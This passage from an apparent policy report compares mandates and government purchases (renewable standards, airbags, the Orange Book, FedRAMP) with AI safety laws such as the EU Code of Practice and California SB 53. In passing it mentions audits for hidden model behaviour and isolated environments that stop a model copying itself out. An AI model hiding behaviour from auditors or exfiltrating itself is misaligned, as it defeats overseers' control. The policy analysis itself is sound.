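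The certificate can make a new wind farm profitable. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour and a proposed wind farm needs $60 to cover its costs, nobody will build it. A $25 certificate raises the owner's revenue to $65, so the project goes ahead. The law funds the farm through suppliers' bills, and the supplier that can build most cheaply can do so on behalf of the rest.

The size of the fixed payment matters a lot. Greenstone and Nath put the average at about $50 per megawatt-hour, roughly half of what suppliers earned for the same amount of electricity in 2011. Barbose reports large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland, where the payments are low for the region. Suppliers there can comply by paying the state, which doesn't add any renewable power.

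A standard can also look more demanding than it is. New Hampshire's standard required 11.5 percent of generation to be renewable seven years after adoption, but the state already had 7.5 percent when the law passed. Greenstone and Nath estimate that after seven years the average state's standard required 5.6 percent of generation to be renewable, but only 2.2 percent beyond what already existed. If existing generators can supply all the certificates, competition pushes the certificate price towards zero. An AI law that required evaluations developers already run would similarly create almost no new demand.

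### Did the standards create the growth?

According to Barbose, annual generation from renewable sources other than hydropower grew by 836 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2025. State renewable portfolio standards, together with the broader clean-electricity standards that some states have added, required 332 terawatt-hours of growth, or 40 percent of the total. Projects linked to these standards made up 44 percent of the renewable capacity added since 2000. Their share was 60 to 70 percent in earlier years and 34 percent in 2025.

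Barbose does not claim that the laws caused all of this. Developers would have built some projects anyway, and early projects might have helped the industry grow elsewhere. Nearly all recent additions in the Northeast serve the standards, but Texas reached its final target in 2008, seven years early, and kept building. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also notes that renewable generation has grown in states with and without standards.

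Feldman and Levinson, in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, tried to estimate how much of the growth in renewable power would not have happened without the standards. They allowed for electricity trade between states, for projects that were already profitable, and for the possibility that this growth affects measures of a standard's strictness. In one version of their analysis, the standards accounted for at most 11 percent of the wind power generated since 2000 and none of the solar power. They say their results vary between versions and are sometimes implausible. One explanation they offer for the small effect is that most standards have been too weak.

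The two studies measure different things, so both could be roughly right. A wind farm can sell certificates to a supplier that needs them even if it would have been worth building without them. The direct effect of the standards is therefore probably well below 40 percent, at least nationally. The evidence on scrubbers is much stronger, because almost nobody bought one without a rule.

### What the standards cost

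The cost estimates differ widely too. Barbose finds that complying with the standards costs about 5 percent of the average electricity bill, ranging from under 1 percent in seven states to over 10 percent in four. These figures mainly cover the extra price of renewable power and certificates. They leave out some costs, such as backup for calm or cloudy periods, new transmission lines and compensation for owners of plants that close early.

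Greenstone and Nath tried to capture the full effects of standards by comparing states that adopted them with states that did not, from 1990 to 2015. Electricity prices were 11 percent higher seven years after adoption and 17 percent higher after twelve. Carbon emissions were 10 to 25 percent lower after seven years, at a cost of $60 to $300 per ton avoided. That range has changed with revisions to the paper. It was $130 to $460 in the 2019 version, and a revised abstract gives $80 to $210 for their preferred versions of the analysis.

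Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher then at Harvard, objected in Axios' *Renewable portfolio standards have delivered cheaper renewable energy* (2019) that the 2019 version averaged the effects of very different laws. Many states had also restructured their electricity markets at about the same time, which could have affected prices. The 2021 version partly addresses these problems by controlling for restructuring, energy-efficiency programmes and several other policies.

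Another reply, the Breakthrough Institute's *In Defense of Technology-Specific Climate Policies*, accepted that the standards were an expensive way to cut emissions in the short run but objected that the study ignored innovation. States had supported wind and solar while they were still expensive, and the price of solar power then fell by 85 percent in ten years and that of wind by 50 percent. Greenstone and Nath acknowledge that their figures leave out any future savings from technological progress caused by the standards.

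Later work hasn't settled whether the standards raised prices. Argosino and Knittel (2025) found that the link between stricter standards and higher prices disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected every state in the same year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that many state standards had raised retail prices, according to pv magazine's *Solar deployment and policies have had a mixed effect on electricity prices* (2025). Utility Dive reports that the same study found no discernible effect on prices from recent large renewable projects built outside the standards with the help of tax incentives.

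Greenstone and Nath's estimates are hard to explain by direct costs alone. If the average state required only 2.2 percent more renewable power after seven years, an 11 percent rise in prices implies either very large indirect costs or some other influence on prices that the study failed to remove. Greenstone and Nath also estimate a fall in emissions two to six times as large as if each unit of new renewable power had replaced a unit of coal power. They suggest that the standards changed which other plants ran and when. Feldman and Levinson, however, find that the standards did little to reduce fossil fuel use. A mandate's costs can spread beyond the equipment it requires, but these studies don't establish by how much.

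### What kind of innovation do mandates bring?

Mandates tend to support whichever permitted technology is cheapest, which helps to explain why wind gained more from them than solar in the research that Popp reviewed. Suppose electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, wind farms need $60 and solar farms need $150. Wind then needs a certificate worth $20, and solar needs one worth $110. As long as developers can build enough wind farms to meet the target, the certificate price stays near $20, which is too low to make solar farms worth building. A feed-in tariff avoids this by guaranteeing solar producers $150 whatever wind costs.

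Some states instead reserve part of their standard for solar power, which has its own certificates and often a higher fixed payment for each missing certificate. Barbose finds that the highest compliance costs come from these reserved shares in states where solar certificates are expensive. The extra money supports a less mature technology, but legislators have to decide in advance that it deserves support.

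If an AI mandate accepted any reasonable safeguard, developers would probably choose misuse classifiers over interpretability-based audits, because classifiers already work as commercial products and can be added without waiting for new science. A regulator that wanted better audits might need to reserve part of the requirement for them or guarantee a payment for each audit that meets a set standard. The guaranteed payment would be the closest equivalent to a feed-in tariff.

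How a rule measures success also affects what inventors try to improve. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) used data from individual power plants to study the effects of scrubber patents. Patents from before 1990, when new plants had to install scrubbers, lowered operating costs, while patents from the period of permit trading increased the share of sulphur dioxide that scrubbers removed.

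The incentives explain the difference. Take a plant whose coal would release 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. A rule that requires 90 percent removal lets it emit 10,000 tons, and its owner gains nothing by emitting less. Under trading, removing 95 percent instead of 90 saves the owner 5,000 permits a year, worth $1 million at $200 each. An AI rule with a pass mark would work like the older standard. If a classifier has to stop 99 percent of test requests, its developer has a reason to make it cheaper but no reason to reach 99.9 percent.

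Taylor and colleagues disagree with Popp, pointing out that most of the improvement in the removal rates of new scrubbers came before 1990, under the traditional standards, and that the trading programme ended work on promising alternatives. They disagree partly because Popp studies how patents affected working plants, while Taylor and colleagues study the design of new equipment. Both agree that strict rules before 1990 encouraged invention.

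How strict a rule is also determines which technologies survive. After 1979, patents for cleaning coal before burning it fell sharply, because commercial methods removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur and could no longer satisfy the rule at new plants. This was efficient if scrubbers were the better technology, but it also ended most of the search for ways to improve coal cleaning. Nemet found a similar narrowing in wind power once the industry had settled on one design. Mandates seem better at improving a design that already works than at producing a new one. The best counterexample among these cases is the three-way converter, which followed a limit that existing equipment could not meet.

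Taylor and colleagues recommend strict standards that governments revise at set intervals, perhaps every five years, so that companies always expect the next one to be tougher. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI. States also sometimes weaken their standards. Arizona has repealed its renewable standard, and New Jersey froze its main 2026 target at the 2025 level, which Barbose says helped lower certificate prices in the region by about $10. A company deciding whether to spend years on a safety technique has to consider that governments might weaken the requirement for it.

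### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

All three mandates had an output that officials could measure. Instruments can record sulphur dioxide in a chimney, carbon monoxide in an exhaust and electricity at a meter, although some carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Some AI safety techniques also have measurable results. An examiner can count how many dangerous test requests a classifier blocks, or how many generated images still carry a detectable mark after cropping. Protection of model weights is harder to measure, because a developer that knows of no theft may have excellent security or may have failed to detect a theft.

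The number of regulated firms probably mattered less than the volume of sales. The second phase of the sulphur dioxide programme covered about 2,500 generating units, and renewable standards apply to most electricity suppliers in a state. But the car rule worked with only a handful of large manufacturers, which sold enough cars to support a converter industry.

There are few frontier developers, and each releases only a few leading models, so they are a poor market for an outside company that sells audits one at a time. Such a company could fail if it lost a single customer. Classifiers, by contrast, process huge numbers of requests, so developers can quickly gain experience running them. If their costs fell with use, as scrubbers' did, a mandate could make them cheaper within months, but developers would have to share what they learned for the whole industry to benefit.

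AI also has a weaker supplier industry. Scrubber companies and catalyst manufacturers stood to gain from strict rules, and regulators could use their technical knowledge to check the claims of utilities and carmakers. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could provide a similar check for dangerous-capability evaluations. But AI developers hold much of the expertise on classifiers and the protection of model weights. If they all told a regulator that a tougher standard was impossible, few outsiders could show that they were wrong.

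AI differs most from renewable electricity in how well a penalty can match the harm from non-compliance. A ban on releasing unsafe models would give a regulator the same problem the EPA had in 1973, particularly if every leading developer missed the deadline. A fixed payment for non-compliance would be easier to enforce and more credible to developers. When an electricity supplier pays instead of buying a tenth of its certificates, the state gets slightly less renewable power than planned, and the payment can roughly match that harm. But a developer that pays to release one model without a working safeguard could cause a disaster whose harm far exceeds any payment it would make.

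## When has a government purchase created a market for a new technology?

When a government buys a technology itself, suppliers that want the contract will meet its terms without the threat of a penalty. But the government pays only for the units it buys, so wider adoption depends on other buyers.

Comparing two US research agencies shows why a technology's first customer matters, that is, a buyer that pays for it before it has an ordinary market. DARPA works for the Defense Department, and Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 to do similar work for the Energy Department. Both take a technology as far as a prototype or small demonstration, and neither has direct authority to commercialise it. Bonvillian and Van Atta (2011), in *ARPA-E and DARPA*, point out that the military services are often the first market for DARPA's technologies, while the Energy Department has no equivalent buyer for ARPA-E's.

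DARPA has also helped create early customers through its own programmes. Its managers saw that new computer chips were becoming too complex for existing design tools, so they paid universities to develop better tools. This work at Stanford led to the Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics workstations. DARPA pushed for the workstations to be commercialised, then helped the chip researchers it funded to acquire them. Those researchers designed better chips, which makers of workstations, servers and PCs could then use.

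Having a buyer ready is not enough if the technology doesn't work. Bonvillian and Van Atta also describe DARPA's research on particle-beam weapons, which the agency ended when the technical problems and costs kept growing.

The integrated circuit, or chip, is probably the best-known product whose first customer was a government. In the early 1960s chips cost too much for most commercial uses, but the designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer needed small, light and reliable electronics. Their orders gave manufacturers experience in mass-producing chips. Prices fell, and commercial buyers eventually took most of the output. Computer makers wanted the same qualities as the missile designers, so manufacturers could sell them much the same product. However, private companies had invented the chip before these orders, and a commercial market would probably have developed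 without them, but later.

### Airbags in government cars

Airbags are a closer parallel to AI safety techniques, because carmakers had a working device but little interest in selling it. General Motors offered airbags on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that the company first promised more than a million cars with airbags, then cut its plan to 150,000, and sold a little over 10,000. Buyers may not have wanted airbags, but many dealers also rarely mentioned them and often talked interested customers out of them, according to a 1976 newspaper survey.

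The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, began two airbag programmes in 1983 and 1984. In one, it paid for airbag kits for 539 state police cars. In the other, it joined the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, in ordering 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags. Ford was the only bidder. The Defense Department bought 300 more, and the General Services Administration later added 1,500 cars from the 1987 model year. Roberts (1989) reports these figures in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*.

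The government paid a high price for airbags, about $1,050 extra per car, or $5.25 million for the first 5,000 cars, according to GAO's audit for Congress, *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). NHTSA covered this, so the agencies that used the cars did not have to. The order for 1,500 more cars cost $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*, or $8,000 for each complete car.

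Officials openly wanted to influence private buyers. When the first cars arrived in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped manufacturers would offer airbags to anyone who wanted one and businesses would order them for their fleets (Dole 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). Ford did offer the system to commercial fleets, and several insurance companies bought Tempos for their staff.

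The government's 1,500 cars made up only about 1.4 percent of the roughly 107,000 cars with driver airbags that Americans bought in the 1987 model year, according to Abeles and colleagues. Mercedes-Benz had started offering airbags in 1984 without any government order. But Ford had only an experimental system from 1981, which its engineers had to adapt to a smaller production car, according to the technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. The federal order gave Ford a customer for the adapted system.

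The cars also produced evidence. GAO warned that the fleet was too small to give statistically significant figures on deaths and injuries, but it expected to learn whether carmakers could produce airbags, whether the airbags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them. Reliability mattered because carmakers feared lawsuits over airbags that inflated without a crash or failed to inflate in one.

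By March 1989 the federal Tempos had covered an estimated 250 million miles and the police cars 65 million. Roberts counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated. Fourteen of the drivers had moderate or serious injuries, and none was hurt more severely. NHTSA knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have. One driver died in a collision with a truck that destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could trigger the airbag, but NHTSA judged that nobody could have survived the crash. Two airbags inflated in parked, empty cars, and both designs were then changed to prevent a repeat.

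### Why did airbags spread?

By the time the first Tempos arrived, the government had also adopted a crash-protection rule. In July 1984 Dole announced that carmakers would have to fit automatic protection, meaning either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves, in 10 percent of their 1987 models. The required share rose to 25 percent, then 40 percent, and reached 100 percent for 1990 models. Each car with an airbag counted as 1.5 cars towards the early targets.

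The figures that Abeles and colleagues compiled for passenger cars show what happened next:

| Model year | Cars sold (millions) | With automatic belts (millions) | With a driver airbag (millions) | Share with a driver airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10.28 | 1.57 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 1989 | 9.77 | 3.90 | 0.63 | 6% |
| 1990 | 9.30 | 6.05 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 1992 | 8.21 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 49% |
| 1994 | 8.99 | 0.95 | 7.24 | 81% |
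| 1997 | 8.26 | 0 | 8.20 | 99% |

Sales of cars with airbags almost quadrupled in 1990, the first year in which every new car had to have automatic protection. This timing suggests that the rule caused the increase. The government ordered fewer than 7,000 cars with airbags in total, far too few to explain a rise of 1.7 million.

Most carmakers first complied with the rule by installing automatic belts, which were cheaper than airbags, so the rule alone doesn't explain why airbags replaced them. Buyers disliked automatic belts, and some may have chosen airbags mainly to avoid them. Chrysler could have used belts, but it made driver airbags standard on six car lines in 1988 (Automotive Fleet, 1988). According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten*, Chrysler planned to put airbags in every car it made in America for the 1990 model year, while Ford planned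 to put them in about half its cars and General Motors in about one in six.

Competition then seems to have driven the spread of airbags. In the 1990 model year, American carmakers put airbags in a third of the cars they sold in the United States, and Japanese carmakers in 6 percent. Two years later the Japanese share was 54 percent, slightly above the American share. Buyers also came to care more about safety. Fewer than a tenth named it as their top priority in surveys from the 1980s, compared with about a third in the 1990s. The amount the average buyer would pay for a driver airbag rose from $331 in 1991 to $512 in 1994.

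Abeles and colleagues think that buyers' interest in safety helped airbags spread, and that airbags in turn made buyers more interested in safety. They cite two economists who called the spread of airbags a "rational market outcome", but everyone they interviewed in the car industry considered regulation the main cause. The industry had fought the rule for years, so it may have had its own reasons for saying this.

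A law signed in December 1991 required both driver and passenger airbags in every new car by September 1997. Of the 8.2 million cars sold in the 1991 model year, 3 million had driver airbags but only about 72,000 had passenger airbags. The law therefore probably did more to spread passenger airbags than driver airbags.

The effect of insurers is harder to judge, but in the late 1980s they probably reinforced demand that regulation and competition had already created. In 1988 the insurer USAA offered a $300 bonus to policyholders who bought or leased a car with an airbag, and it soon cut their premiums for medical and injury cover by 60 percent. Other large insurers offered discounts of 30 to 40 percent. But Allstate had offered a 30 percent discount in 1973 with little effect.

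Some safety advocates credit the federal order with setting off the competition between carmakers. It may have brought Ford into the market earlier, and the crash records gave every carmaker evidence to answer doubts about reliability. Both would have mattered much less without the rule, which made carmakers choose between airbags and a cheaper device that their customers disliked. NHTSA estimated in 2003 that airbags had saved 12,776 lives.

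### The Orange Book

The Defense Department tried to create a market for highly secure computers, and mostly failed. By 1970 many computers served several people at once, and some military offices wanted to store secret files on machines that people without security clearance could also use. A 1972 report for the Air Force estimated that the lack of computers secure enough for this cost $100 million a year.

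The department first tried to fund the development itself. It dropped one early system after a review found too many risks and limitations, and another project ended in 1976 when its funding arrangements failed. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish security criteria, rate commercial products against them and rely on vendors to compete for the higher ratings. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a history of the scheme by someone who reviewed the criteria before they were published.

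The Orange Book, officially the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, came out in August 1983. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) rated products in these classes, from least to most secure:

- **D** gave minimal protection.
- **C1 and C2** let users decide who could open their files. C2 also required a record of what each user did.
- **B1, B2 and B3** required the computer to enforce labels such as Secret and Top Secret, whatever the user wanted, with a stricter design at each step.
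- **A1** also required formal verification of the design.

Under the B rules, a program that had read a Top Secret file could not copy its contents into a file that someone with only Secret clearance could open. The centre expected vendors to earn C2 quickly with their existing products and then add labels to reach B1, which its staff called "training wheels". It expected them to move on from there to B2 and above, which offered the most important security gains.

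By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Three products had reached B1, and vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2, some for new versions of the same product.

One problem was that vendors could not predict how evaluators would interpret the criteria. An early draft had listed IBM's RACF, a security product for mainframe computers, as likely to earn a C2 rating. In 1984 it received only a C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that providing this guarantee would slow the computer down too much, but a competing product provided it and earned a C2.

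Other disputes were about wording. C2 required controls on "named objects" such as files, but vendors and evaluators disagreed over whether the term included the channels programs use to send each other messages. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and probably knew what they meant, but other people carried out the evaluations. An online forum for these arguments had collected more than 2,500 entries by 2000.

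Evaluators also wanted detailed design documents at the C2 and B1 levels, where the Orange Book required little documentation. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which served the evaluators rather than the engineers building the product. The centre completed only two to four evaluations a year until 1991.

A bigger problem was that few customers wanted the most secure systems. Lipner says this was true of government customers too. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

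The controls made the systems difficult to use. The Naval Research Laboratory found a military message system based on the same security model almost unusable. Someone answering a message often needs to move information between levels of secrecy, which the model forbids. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs, but each exemption weakened the guarantee the model was supposed to provide. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) adds that designers could not, in practice, eliminate covert channels, which are indirect ways for a program to leak information.

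Computing was also changing. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied to stand-alone computers. Within a few years, customers were networking their machines and exchanging email, which made strict separation between levels of secrecy harder to tolerate.

Commercial customers had little use for the labels. A bank has confidential files, but it doesn't usually give its staff military clearances. The centre had assumed that businesses would value the same controls as the armed forces did, but by 1990 it was clear that businesses would not use them.

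### Settling for C2

The government then aimed for a lower level of security. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, more than in the first six years of the scheme combined. Most vendors sought a C2 rating for their standard operating systems, so government buyers could find few commercial ones without it.

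C2 required much less than B2 and caused commercial customers little inconvenience, so vendors could sell the same product to government and commercial customers. The features that C2 required are common in computers today, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Businesses that shared computers had their own reasons to control who opened which files, so the government may only have sped up the features' adoption.

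A rating was also weak evidence of security. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding and publicising flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. By then an international scheme, the Common Criteria, was replacing the Orange Book, and for some years Common Criteria evaluators also demanded extensive design documents. The scheme's members eventually concluded that these detailed examinations brought no benefit, and switched to using fixed tests to check narrowly defined security features. In 2014 the American branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

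Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. It made vendors take more notice of security and began a tradition of government evaluation, but it diverted researchers and companies into years of work on controls and documents that customers did not use.

### From purchasing terms to market requirements

Three later US schemes spread much more widely. One was Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy computer and communications products that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how far their products complied. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the law as an example of a purchasing standard that changed a commercial market without regulating it. Other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same compliance documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility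 into every product than to keep separate federal and commercial versions.

Section 508 was law from the start, but FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should assess cloud security. Agencies could share one assessment instead of each doing their own, and approval soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress later wrote the programme into law.

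The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took longer. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on how agencies handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Defense Department later built a certification scheme for its contractors, and a clause in some contracts now requires a specified level of certification. Lobbying by contractors against the scheme narrowed it and delayed its introduction by years, but few contractors stopped selling to the department.

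Tillipman argues that giving bidders credit for meeting a condition is often more powerful at first than excluding those that fail it, because companies respond before anyone has announced a requirement. Agencies may later make the condition compulsory, she says. She expects something similar in AI, with agencies favouring developers that submit their models for voluntary government testing.

Her account covers how the three schemes gained their force but doesn't measure what they achieved. A vendor can publish an accessibility report for software that a blind person still struggles to use, and a contractor can hold a security certificate while attackers read its email. Showing better outcomes would require something like tests with disabled users, or a comparison of thefts from certified and uncertified companies. The Orange Book is a reason not to assume that certified companies would do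 better.

Airbags were easier to evaluate because investigators could examine each crash and see whether the airbag had inflated and how badly the driver was hurt. A contractor's cybersecurity is as hard to measure as the protection of model weights, so agencies rely on documents, which suppliers can become very good at producing without improving their security.

### Conditions on research grants

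A government can also influence what recipients of its funding buy. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. These suppliers check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence, such as part of a deadly virus, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

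Too few suppliers screen orders because screening costs them money and delays some orders, while most of the people it protects are not customers. A supplier that screens can lose business to one that doesn't. Making federal grants conditional on screening would offset that loss, because a supplier that refused to screen would lose its federally funded customers.

However, someone planning an attack probably wouldn't be using a federal grant, so the condition improves safety only if suppliers screen everyone's orders. Even then, an attacker could buy from a supplier that sells nothing to federally funded researchers. In May 2025 an executive order directed the science office to revise or replace the framework. That made it risky for suppliers to invest in screening only because they expected the condition to bring them customers.

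### When do other buyers get the same product?

When a government requires a feature, a supplier can add it to everything it sells, make a separate version for the government, or give up the government's business. A software company might, for example, earn $10 million a year in profit from government contracts, before the cost of any new feature, and have to spend $4 million a year to maintain a separate government version.

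If the feature costs $1 million a year to include in every product and commercial customers don't mind it, the company will include it everywhere. This is how Section 508 spread accessibility features. If the feature also drives away commercial customers worth $20 million a year in profit, the company will make a separate version for the government, and the commercial market won't change. If the separate version costs $15 million a year, the company will leave the government market. Digital Equipment and IBM seem to have faced something like this last choice with their high-security systems.

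A small government order can therefore have a wide effect if the feature is cheap to include and other customers like it or don't notice it. Car buyers, for example, could ignore an airbag until they needed it. Even a much larger order may have no effect outside government if the feature makes the product worse for other customers, as the B2 controls did by making computers harder to use.

It also helps if suppliers can tell in advance whether they will pass. Under the crash-protection rule, a carmaker could crash a car containing dummies into a fixed barrier at a set speed and measure the result itself. A computer vendor had to build its product before it learned how the evaluators interpreted the criteria. The Common Criteria later adopted clearer tests, but these checked much less.

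Protecting model weights is more like accessibility than like the B2 controls. If a developer sells the same model to agencies and businesses, guarding only the government's copy achieves little, because a thief can steal the commercial copy instead. The developer would have to protect both, and its commercial customers would barely notice. Strict misuse classifiers are more likely to lead to separate versions. If a government contract required a classifier that also blocked many harmless questions about biology, a developer could supply that version to the agency and keep a looser one for everyone else.

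## Which safety methods do AI laws now require?

Most AI laws leave the choice of safeguards to the frontier developer. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The European Union's rules go further by calling for dangerous-capability evaluations and listing ways to protect model weights. None of these laws sets a minimum performance level for a safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests that a misuse classifier must block.

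| Law or code | Kind of duty | Techniques a developer would have to adopt | Outside assessor | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Mostly process requirements, with a flexible design standard for security | Dangerous-capability evaluations and protection of model weights | Yes, with exemptions | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Performance standard without a number | Marking of AI-generated content | No | August 2026 |
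| California SB 53 | Process requirement | Whatever its own plan promises | No, but the plan must cover the subject | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors | None | Only if the developer wants one | Auditors must register by January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Process requirement | Whatever its own plan promises | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Process requirement and a duty to hire an outside assessor | Whatever its own plan promises | Yes, every year from 2028 | January 2027 |
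| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | None | Promised, but not enforceable | Signed September 2026 |

No law in the table requires an interpretability-based audit.

### The EU's rules for the riskiest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its duties are broad, so the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet them. Developers can also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

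Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to do before releasing a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
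3. Compare the results with the developer's own limits for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin.
4. If the risk is too high, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.
5. Send a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that regulates these models.

In the third step, the developer in effect writes its own performance standard. It must set measurable limits and justify them, but the Code doesn't specify how much help with a nerve agent is too much. Two developers with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions and both comply, unless the AI Office rejected one of the justifications.

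The Code creates its clearest demand for dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and their testers must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. Testers also need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, a suitable testing period is at least 20 business days. A four-week delay to the hypothetical developer's release, which brings in a tenth of its sales, would postpone about $385 million of revenue. A developer that ran the tests alongside its other preparations would postpone much less.

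Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exemptions. A model is exempt if it is no more dangerous than an earlier model that has already passed the process. A developer is also exempt if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

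Security is the part of the Code closest to a design standard. Its list of measures includes:

- a register of every device and location where the developer stores model weights
- encryption of stored weights to at least a 256-bit standard
- multi-factor authentication for anyone with access
- background checks on staff who could read or change unreleased weights
- isolated computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out

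A developer can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. It also sets its own security goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. It must plan for criminals and disloyal staff, but whether it plans for a foreign intelligence service depends on which attackers it expects. The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

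The Code requires appropriate safeguards that hold up against people trying to get around them. It mentions misuse classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, only as an example, alongside training the model to refuse and limiting who can use it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would probably choose a classifier anyway.

The Code does little to encourage interpretability-based audits. Evaluators should have access to a model's internal computations where appropriate, which would make an audit possible, but the Code doesn't require anyone to carry one out. The hypothetical developer could decline its $100 million audit for hidden behaviour and still comply.

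### Marks that software can read

The AI Act requires content that AI has generated or edited to carry a mark that software can detect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This is a performance standard because providers can choose the marking method, but it doesn't specify how often the mark must survive cropping or compression.

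The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, had delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

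More than 180 organisations had signed a separate voluntary code on marking and labelling by the time enforcement began. The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs, so signing mainly gives it a documented way to show compliance. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many marks survive ordinary editing.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed at frontier developers' safety practices. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than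 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The plan must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could apparently comply by describing a modest security programme and then running it. It would have to do some risk assessment, because it must publish a summary of the results before or when it releases a new model, but it would choose the tests.

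The law constrains a developer more once its plan exists, because the developer can then face a penalty for breaking the plan or for making a materially false statement about following it. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's plan includes a yearly audit for hidden behaviour and a rival's does not. If both skip the audit, only the first has broken the law.

A developer can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule allows changes like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Publication may still discourage developers from weakening their plans, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two versions.

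California's legislators had considered stronger terms in earlier proposals, including third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to the law firm Steptoe. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law left out third-party audits and lowered the fines.

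New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days for most critical incidents, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines don't require any particular safeguard, but developers have to monitor their models well enough to notice an incident before they can report it.

### Two kinds of audit law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the audit that the other two states had dropped. It is otherwise very similar to their laws, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

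In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own plan require, which might involve reading test records and interviewing staff. An interpretability-based audit would examine the model's internal computations, but the main duties do not require this. If the plan promises a test for hidden behaviour and the developer skips it, the auditor can report that, but a developer whose plan never mentions such a test may pass without one.

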